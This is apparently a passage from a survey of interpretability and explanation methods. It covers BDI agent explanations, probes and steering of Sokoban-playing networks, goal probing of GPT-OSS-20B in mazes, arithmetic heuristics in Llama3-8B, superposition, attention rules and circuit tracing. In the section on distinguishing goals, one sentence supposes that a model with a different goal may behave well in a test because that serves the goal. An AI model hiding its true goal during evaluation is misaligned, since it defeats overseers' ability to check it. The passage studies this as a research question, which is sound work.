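Suppose a cook forms the goal of flipping a pancake and recalls it 10 times in the first second. The goal's activation is then ln(10 ÷ 1), or about 2.3. If the cook then thinks about other things, the activation falls to ln(10 ÷ 5), or about 0.7, by the time the goal is 25 seconds old. By then the phone has rung, and the four-second-old goal of answering it, also recalled 10 times, has an activation of ln(10 ÷ 2), or about 1.6. The cook answers the phone because that goal has the higher activation.

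To get back to the pancake, the cook needs a cue. If the cook was looking at the pan when forming the goal, seeing the pan again might raise the goal's activation by 1.5 to 2.2, making it the most active goal again. Altmann and Trafton argue that a suspended goal can't normally return without such a cue, and that the person must have linked the cue to the goal before suspending it.

Altmann and Trafton's main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest of four disks to peg C, the player plans backwards. Disk 3 must go to B, so disk 2 must go to C, so disk 1 must go to B. The player returns to the goal for disk 3 only after two moves, five to ten seconds later, with other thinking in between. A stack would return that goal intact, but ordinary memory would probably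 have lost it. Altmann and Trafton therefore built a simulation that used cues from the puzzle itself instead of a stack, and tested it against the times and errors of real players.

The Scorecard in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* treats the two ideas as one when it describes goal stacks as showing the goals that are "most activated". In a strict stack, a goal is either on top or it isn't. If goals have degrees of activation, a display that names only the winner leaves out important information about how close its rivals were. If the winning goal is at 1.6 and a rival is at 1.5, the rival might win next time, because activation in this model fluctuates at random. If the nearest rival is at 0.2, the winning goal is a much better explanation of what the system did.

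### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The missing mixer shows why an explanation usually needs beliefs as well as goals. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that store both. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes each plan as a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a list of steps. For our robot, the goal of mixing might trigger a plan whose condition is that there is no mixer and whose steps are to take a spoon and stir. A step can itself be a plan, so the agent's intentions form a hierarchy.

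*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents all of an agent's options as a goal-plan tree. Some nodes require the agent to do everything below them, and others require it to choose one branch. In the main example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen, the office of a colleague called Ann, or a shop. Getting coffee from the kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or someone else's.

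Suppose the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it fetched the card, the program collects three types of factor:

- Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The program skips nodes that only offer a choice, because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee".
- Beliefs include the conditions that made the action possible and the conditions that ruled out other options.
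- Valuings are preferences among the options that were available.

This gives six factors here. The agent wants kitchen coffee, has its own card, and believes that a staff card is available and that Ann is out. It also prefers its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

People often have a particular alternative in mind when they ask why. If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, most of the six factors are irrelevant, because they would apply equally to the colleague's card. Winikoff's program removes the goals and conditions that the two actions share, but keeps the point in the tree where they diverge. The two remaining factors are that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use that card.

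In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive explanations saved more length as the full explanations grew. Once full explanations had more than 10 factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

Like MYCIN's rules, the desires and beliefs in these explanations are faithful because the program takes them from the structure that the agent uses to act. The valuings deserve more suspicion. When several options were available, the basic method reports that the agent preferred the one it took, even if the agent took the first suitable plan in its file without comparing it to the others. Winikoff's trees have a separate type of node for choices made in a fixed order, and the program reports no preference for those. If a developer uses the ordinary type of choice node for such an agent, the explanation will include a preference that the agent never had. Developers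 can also add the values behind a choice to the tree, as Winikoff points out, which gives the preference some content. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* instead uses a log and returns the smallest set of recorded events that shows where the alternative became impossible.

### How much of the tree do people want?

A goal alone tends not to explain an action well. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that sometimes did unexpected things. In one scenario, the user asks it to load cups into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the cups but goes to the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door with its hands full. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations that gave only the high-level goal averaged 1.59. Those that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38, higher than long lists of the robot's beliefs (3.88) or intentions (3.34).

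The low score for goals is not surprising, since the user had set the goal and already knew it. The goal just above an action can be more informative. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues had 30 people rate explanations of 11 actions by a pancake-making agent. Each person saw one of three types: the nearest goal above the action, the belief that made it possible, or what the agent would do next. The nearest goal was rated slightly higher on average, but the best type varied with the action, and they concluded that the explanation of every action needed at least one element besides the nearest goal. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

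People may not want every detail in an explanation. In a 2026 study, Winikoff gave one group of participants full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third none. Everyone read about three decisions by a pancake robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. Of 161 responses, Winikoff dropped 30 from people who had failed at least one attention check and 27 with inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

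For the robot that mixed by hand, the full explanation listed two goals and the missing mixer. The contrastive version was "I did this because I do not have a mixer."

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (P = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (P = 0.042). In two of the six scenarios, people who saw contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing.

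But full explanations did no better than no explanation. Median trust was higher with no explanation (3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone) than with full explanations, though not significantly. (The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in different orders in different places, but both are below 3.33.) In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none (P = 0.010 and P = 0.012). Contrastive explanations did not significantly increase trust or confidence compared with no explanation. Winikoff suggests that an explanation that is too long or complex may reduce trust.

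When participants later compared the two versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. One of the contrastive version's failures was its explanation of why the robot flipped a pancake: "I did this because I have a spatula." The program had built this to answer why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air. It had filtered out the fact that the first side was ready, which anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know. Letting users name the alternative would avoid this problem.

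A wording mistake may also have hurt the full explanations in two of the drone scenarios. The drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation gave its task as guiding the first responder. The contrastive version didn't mention the task, so it didn't contain the mistake. This can't account for the pancake results, but the difference in trust for the drone was small enough that the mistake might have affected it.

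The larger problem is that all six decisions were sensible, so the study could only measure whether explanations raised people's opinion of a system that was deciding well. A full explanation that lowers confidence in a good decision might also help someone catch a bad one. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves and found that most approaches were still only concepts, with no standard method of evaluation for settling such questions.

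### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

A BDI agent can report its goals because a programmer wrote them down. A network that learns by trial and error has no such list, so researchers have to look for its goals in its activations. The most detailed attempts so far concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

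*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned the game over 250 million moves. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. "Model-free" means it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance. It still plays as if it were planning, but a large collection of learned habits might produce the same play.

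If the network plans, its activations should contain information about moves it hasn't made yet. Bush and colleagues chose two properties to look for in each square of the board:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Bush and colleagues let the network play 3,000 games, labelled every square with what happened later, and trained probes to predict the labels. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, so the position of the boxes alone does not explain their accuracy. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes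 from boxes to targets.

Some of the drawings show the network revising a plan, for example by switching a box to another target. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate with each extra round of computation, which is consistent with the network still searching.

To find out whether the plans affected the moves, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network takes the short route. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each value, and adding that list to a square's activations pushes them towards that value:

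new activations = old activations + weights for the chosen value.

They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
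| Push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Most work on syntax trees lacks this type of test. The plan can be decoded from the network, and changing it changes what the network does many moves later. In the last column, random weights of similar size sent the player the long way about three times in ten, so part of the effect comes from merely disrupting the short route.

### Reading the channels directly

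In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another network of the same design without training any probes. This network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations with one number per square of the board. They inspected all of them and found 59 that store future moves, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels combine several directions.

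Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the groups differ in size, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The channels also gave better control than probes. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network take a different move 86.3% of the time by changing the box channels, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the player's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to the probes' reliance on channels that correlate with the plan but don't produce it. Their summary that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation is too strong, because the probes' weights often did change behaviour, but probes do seem to mix the plan with its by-products.

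They could then follow how the network builds a plan:

1. Weights that respond to the board raise the activations next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings by a square or so at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target, until the two ends meet.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase it.
4. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

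In one puzzle, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, with "down" slightly stronger, and within a couple of steps "down" had suppressed "right". When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

The network works on several boxes at once, and the strongest plan controls the next move. This looks more like Altmann and Trafton's competing goals than like a stack. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is over.

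This success depended on several conditions. The network is small enough for people to look at every channel. Its activations have the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan about a given square. The game has only four moves, and replaying a finished game is enough to get the correct label for every square. Most importantly, everyone already knew that the goal was to get boxes onto targets, so it was obvious what a plan would contain. Even with these advantages, 21 channels remained unlabelled.

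### A language model in a grid world

Language models offer almost none of these advantages. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a similar analysis on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a complete map of a maze as text, reasoned in words, and then moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

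The model mostly behaved as one would expect of something trying to reach the goal. It chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

The model also picked up useless keys. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

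Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began to reason and just after it finished. One set of probes reconstructed the maze by labelling each square. In 11 × 11 mazes, a probe that could only take weighted sums got 39.1% of squares right, while a small neural network got 75.7%. The reconstructed maps usually had the player and the goal in about the right area but often got the walls wrong.

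Another set of probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves in one go.

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the maze | about 75% | about 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The activations contained more information about the maze before reasoning and more about the next move after it. For plans of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning were again more informative, but the probe got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some trace of a longer plan, but far too little to use as an explanation.

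The researchers used the maps to test whether moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze represented by the model's activations. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

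This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The decoded map accounted for 57.9% of the model's moves, while the real maze accounted for about 87%. Because there are only four possible moves, a blurry map will also make some wrong moves look right by luck, so the 57.9% needs to be compared with the score for maps that are wrong at random. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the player and the goal, the decoded maps matched more of the moves than the real maze did. They take this as a sign that the model is unsure where things are, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

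The interventions mostly failed. The researchers replaced activations with those from a maze in which the player or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or right before the move. Replacing activations in a single layer where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. So the map can be decoded there, but nobody has shown that the model uses that copy to choose a move.

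### Goals that nobody thought to name

A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect. The maze probes could label a square as the player, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the maze. None of these labels fits a useless key that attracts the model, so a decoded map would have shown only a model heading for the goal square.

Behaviour can reveal a goal that researchers haven't named. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the shortest route and found, without any probe, that it was drawn towards the key. Moves that the named goals don't predict are a reason to look for another goal. In a small network, researchers can also start from the channels and work out what each one does, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. In their erasure test, the 37 channels outside the plan together accounted for a fairly small drop in performance, which limits how much they can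 have missed. But they could still have missed a goal that rarely affects whether the puzzle gets solved.

### One behaviour, several goals

A robot that loads cups into a dishwasher may be trying to clear the table or to fill the dishwasher. Watching it load more cups won't show which goal it has, for the same reason that looking at additional ordinary applicants couldn't distinguish the debt rule from the history rule.

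In Sokoban, the network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the plan for that route is finished first. Plans grow only a few squares at a time, so a short route usually links a box to its target before the others do and suppresses them. A goal of saving steps could also explain the choice, since training penalised every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent the length of a route.

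One reply is that experiments can distinguish between goals that look the same in ordinary behaviour. An experimenter could put a clean cup on the table and see whether the robot puts it in the dishwasher or back on the shelf. Taufeeque and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes, which would be unexpected if its goal were to save steps. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can design its surroundings. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. A model may miss its goal through lack of ability, and one with a different goal may behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. For such systems, experiments answer the objection only when combined with evidence from the activations.

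### Why this goal?

Even a perfectly decoded plan only shows where the box is going, not why the network is trying to put boxes on targets. Similarly, the pancake robot's chain of purposes ends at "make pancakes" and doesn't explain why the robot has that goal.

An explanation can often stop at a goal without saying where the goal came from. Clancey dealt with the endless chain of reasons behind a medical rule by stopping at something the listener already understands, and someone who ordered pancakes doesn't need to hear why the robot is making them. When the origin of a goal does matter, researchers can investigate it separately. In Sokoban, they can trace a network's plan back to the weights that respond to boxes and targets. The network developed those weights because training rewarded it for getting boxes onto targets.

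The language model's instructions explain why it heads for the goal square, but not why it detours to pick up the useless key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions didn't fully override this association. A simple test would be to describe the key as a pebble and see whether the model still detours to pick it up.

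## Extracting rules from inside a language model

Something in the weights of GPT-OSS-20B makes it pick up useless keys, but nobody can find a rule about keys there. Training doesn't require a model to contain separate, readable rules. An answer usually comes from many weak patterns added together, and what a unit contributes depends on the surrounding text. Many researchers also believe that features share units, although others have disputed this since October 2026.

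Researchers can still extract rules of a limited kind. Arithmetic is a good place to start, because they can run the model on thousands of sums and see which ones activate a given unit.

### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. Most of the results are for Llama3-8B, which reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token (a piece of text that the model processes as one item).

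To find the parts that matter, they used activation patching, as Kumon and Yanaka later did for sentences with gaps. They swapped in activations from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the prediction moved from 158 towards 38. A few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately, build up the answer there. About 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough to get the sums right.

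Many of these units respond to a pattern that a person can recognise. One unit in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it falls within a certain range. These often supply information to later layers rather than favouring any answer directly.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Here is how it could produce 158, with invented units and scores:

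| The unit raises the score of | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| results from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| even results | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| results ending in 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| results from 140 to 160 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The answer 158 wins although no unit computes it. Without the first unit, 158 would drop to 1.9 and tie with 148.

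The real model uses about 3,200 important units for each operation, and roughly 45% of them are unique to that operation. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the units into types of pattern. They assigned a unit to a type if the sums that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the sums that fit the pattern.

They then switched units off to check that the patterns mattered. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on sums that didn't fit the pattern. Choosing the units for each sum separately, based on all the patterns it fits, had a larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such units per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero.

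The model's mistakes are harder to explain. The sums it got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, so too few matches can't be the reason. Together, though, those units raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

Each pattern could be written as a decision rule, but the model answered 158 because of the whole total, not any single pattern. A complete explanation would therefore be a points system with thousands of entries. The researchers acknowledge that the list of patterns also depends on what they thought to look for, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The experiments don't cover cases where a model writes out its working, as current models usually do for difficult sums.

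### Features that share units

Units that respond to ordinary text are harder to label than those that respond to sums. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous unit in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network that has more features to represent than it has units can store them as overlapping directions in its activations, so that each unit takes part in several features.

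For example, two units have room for three features if the directions are 120° apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first unit has a value of −0.5 for both B and C, so we can't tell them apart from that unit alone. But we can recover the features by multiplying the activations by each direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B come out at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at the same time.

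A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from data. For a list of activations *x*, it computes how active each feature *j* is and then tries to rebuild *x* from the features:

fⱼ(x) = max(0, x · eⱼ)
x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ.

The direction *e*ⱼ detects the feature, and *d*ⱼ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction accurate, with a penalty for too many features being active at once. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 24,576 features for only 768 activations. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out what each one means afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

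Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks superposition was mostly the wrong explanation, even for an example that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation) had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. Apparent jumbles often result from gradual growth, according to Cammarata. For example, one unit first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job.

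Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by looking at both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in texts about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the unit adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

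*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a middle position. Linsefors expects features to overlap in the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in MLP neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. If that is right, sparse autoencoders remain useful for the residual stream.

Even if every unit turns out to have a clear meaning, an explanation of a decision still has to name the units that produced it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested a model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Keeping just the 320 most active of the 4,096 units in each layer's chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The paper presents it as good news that so few units are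 needed at a time, but 320 units per layer for every token is far more than anyone could read.

Larger models may be worse in this respect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units needed rose about twentyfold. So explanations can get longer as models grow, even if each unit is easy to read.

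### Deriving rules from attention

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) aimed to describe features with explicit rules instead of by reading examples. They worked with attention heads, whose equations are simple enough to rewrite in terms of features.

For the current token *t*, an attention head takes a weighted average of the activations at that token and all earlier ones:

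y = a₁Wx₁ + a₂Wx₂ + … + aₜWxₜ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of activations at token *i*, *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that token *i* receives, and *W* is a fixed matrix of weights. The shares add up to 1.

Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the head's output, so *y* also has features. Take one of these output features, with direction *u*. Replacing each *x*ᵢ with the features active at that token gives

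activation of u = max(0, Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢ × fₖ(xᵢ) × value(k)),

where value(k) measures how well feature *k*, once multiplied by *W*, lines up with *u*. A positive value raises the output feature and a negative value lowers it.

The attention shares depend on features as well. Each token *i* gets a score

sᵢ = Σ_q Σₖ f_q(xₜ) × fₖ(xᵢ) × match(q, k),

and its share *a*ᵢ is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens. The match is a fixed number for each pair of features. It is high if a feature *q* at the current token makes the head attend to tokens with feature *k*.

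Three types of rule follow from these equations:

- A promoting rule applies when *k* has a positive value and a high match with *q*. If *k* appears somewhere before *q*, the output feature becomes more active. An illustration is that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- A suppressing rule applies when *k* has a negative value and a high match with *q*. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English".
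- A counting rule applies when promoting and suppressing features compete. Suppose *n* tokens each have a value of 0.1, *m* tokens each have a value of −0.1, and all of them get equal attention. The sum is 0.1 × (n − m) ÷ (n + m), so the output feature is active only if *n* is greater than *m*.

One promoting rule from the first layer of GPT-2 small is "If" followed later by "then". This pair explains most of what its output feature responds to. Another feature responds to text about cars and has a longer list of pairs, such as "vehicle" with "sober" or "cruise", any of which is enough to promote it. A third feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

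Finding the rules requires a search, because 24,576 input features make about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest values and, for each of them, the 100 features with the highest match. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating each pair's effect on the output feature using a small sample of text.

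The rules were tested on 100 randomly chosen features from each attention head in GPT-2 small. They had to predict whether a feature would be active at a given point in a text. About 100 promoting rules were enough to describe most features well. The fit was worse in later layers, and features there needed more rules. This may be because later layers respond to longer patterns, with three or more parts, or because the autoencoder's features are not the right ones.

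Even a small model can have a great many rules to read, however well they fit. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoder for each head has 2,048 output features. At 100 rules per feature, that comes to about 29 million rules for the attention heads.

The rules are also less self-contained than "Montreal … speaks" suggests. In the first layer, each input corresponds to one token, so a rule can be written in actual words. In later layers, the rules refer to features that need their own descriptions, and the MLPs between the layers have no rules. The method also doesn't describe the output feature, so a person still has to look at examples to learn what a rule promotes.

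### The exceptions that examples leave out

Rules that suppress a feature are the strongest argument for extracting rules instead of reading examples. One feature in the first layer is active when "://" is followed later by "com", but much less active if the address contains "twitter". Its strongest examples include the address of a CNBC video but would not include a Twitter address, so someone reading them would probably label the feature "the end of a web address" and miss the exception. The exception could in principle be found among the texts that don't activate the feature, but nearly all of those have nothing to do with web addresses.

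The scores also show how the exception works. The value is 0.119 for "://" and only −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly. However, it has a higher match with "com" (0.097 against 0.079) and so draws attention away from "://". Suppose that each of these features has an activation of 1 and that "://" normally gets 80% of the attention, which contributes 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. If "twitter" takes half of that attention, the total is

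0.4 × 0.119 + 0.4 × (−0.007) = 0.045.

The output feature loses more than half of its activation, almost entirely because "://" gets less attention.

Friedman and colleagues checked this effect by adding suppressing words to the start of texts that activated a feature. The average activation fell further with each extra copy, up to four. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the examples that fit a promoting rule also contain a suppressing feature.

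Their figures for how many features have a suppressing rule are inconsistent. For the first layer, the abstract gives over a quarter and the introduction gives over a third. The results section refers to a majority, apparently across all layers, and an appendix chart shows the share rising in later layers. The results section and the appendix also describe slightly different ways of choosing which pair of features to check. It seems safe to conclude that suppressing rules are common from the first layer onwards. The true share could be even higher, since they checked only one pair per feature.

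This also makes the good fit of the promoting rules less impressive. The test compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it. Random texts very rarely contain a Twitter address, so a rule that ignores the exception scores almost as well as one that includes it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test rarely includes such near misses.

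### MechaRule

The attention rules describe what activates a feature but not whether the feature affects an answer. Sovrano and colleagues start from the answers instead. Their method, MechaRule, looks for units that change an answer when switched off, and then for a rule that predicts which answers will change. On arithmetic, it works as follows:

1. **Propose conditions.** The model under study answers sums with numbers from 0 to 299. Another language model looks at batches of right and wrong answers and suggests conditions that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A program must be able to check each condition.
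2. **Split the data.** RuleSHAP, the rule-fitting method described earlier, combines the conditions into rules that predict which sums the model gets right. Each of the five best rules divides the sums into those that match it and those that don't.
3. **Switch off groups of units.** A fast approximate method draws up a shortlist of units, which for one model had 43,008 entries. MechaRule then replaces the activations of a whole group with their averages while the model writes its answer, and counts how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
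4. **Narrow down.** If a group might change at least 20% of the answers on either side of the split, MechaRule divides it in two and tests both halves. It drops groups that almost certainly fall below 20%, and continues until only single units remain.
5. **Attach a rule.** For each remaining unit, MechaRule records which answers change when that unit alone is off, and runs RuleSHAP again to predict them.

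In one search, switching off a group of 475 units in Qwen2-7B reduced its accuracy to 1% or less on questions it had previously answered correctly. Switching off one half of the group left accuracy above 80%, but switching off the other half did as much damage as switching off the whole group. Further halving led to a single unit whose loss reduced accuracy to 3% or less.

To find units whose loss breaks correct answers, MechaRule searched by groups and needed only 2% to 4% of the tests that checking every unit would take. It found 456 of the 596 units that a full check found, including all 89 that changed at least half of the answers. It did badly at finding units whose loss corrects wrong answers, with only 24 of 207 found. The search relies on a unit's effect still being visible when the rest of its group is off too, which often isn't the case for these units.

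The rules had to predict the changed answers in sums not used to fit them, with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

| Model | Sums answered correctly | Influential units | Units with a good enough rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

Sovrano and colleagues also ran the three models on a second task. Across all six settings, 399 of 1,749 influential units (23%) received a rule that met the standard, compared with about half for arithmetic alone.

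Some of these numbers need caution. For Qwen2-7B, only 41 units met the standard when RuleSHAP chose and scored the rules on all the data. Rules normally fit better on the data used to choose them, so this low count is odd and makes the 114 look fragile. GPT-J solved only 2% of the sums, so its 310 units are weak evidence of how a model does arithmetic successfully. When the researchers shuffled the labels in step 2 to produce meaningless splits, 124 units across the six settings still received a good enough rule. The real splits clearly helped, but they were not responsible for every rule.

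Nikankin and colleagues studied the units inside an MLP, while Sovrano and colleagues' MechaRule switches off single numbers in the MLP's output, to which many of those inner units contribute. In Qwen2-7B, 42 of the 50 MechaRule units with the largest effects were in layers 3 and 4, whereas Nikankin and colleagues focused on the second half of the network, where the answer becomes readable. An early unit can be essential because later layers depend on it, even if it does nothing to favour a particular answer.

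Suppose a unit's rule is "the result is between 175 and 200". The rule predicts that the model will get those sums wrong without the unit. It doesn't explain what the unit contributes when it is on, or how the model gets from that range to 187. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the units are necessary for the answer, not that they are sufficient. The other 1,350 influential units have no adequate rule. They may respond to conditions that nobody proposed or that no short rule could express.

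The reported 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's errors corrected by switching off units includes every error that switching off just one of the 135 units would correct. That unit can differ from one error to the next, so no single change to the model would correct that many errors.

### Tracing one answer through the network

Circuit tracing follows a single output back through the network instead of extracting general rules. It relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image generators, explains that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a whole MLP. Replacing each MLP with its transcoder gives a model whose steps run from feature to feature.

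*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to build an attribution graph from this replacement model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features that are active for this prompt, and the possible outputs. An arrow from *s* to *t* has the strength

A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t.

In the prompt "The capital of the country that contains Lyon is", the input "Lyon" might activate a "France" feature at 4 (all numbers here are invented). If the weight from "France" to the output "Paris" is 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for capital cities with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to "Paris" would add 1.2. A program removes the weakest arrows, and people then group and label the remaining features to produce a readable circuit.

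An attribution graph is more like a parse graph than a decision rule, because it records how the model put one output together. It can suggest that the model first identified the country as France and then looked up its capital. But it doesn't show that the model would do the same for Osaka, which needs another graph. And because the graph describes the replacement model, checking whether the "France" feature matters in the original model requires intervening on the original.

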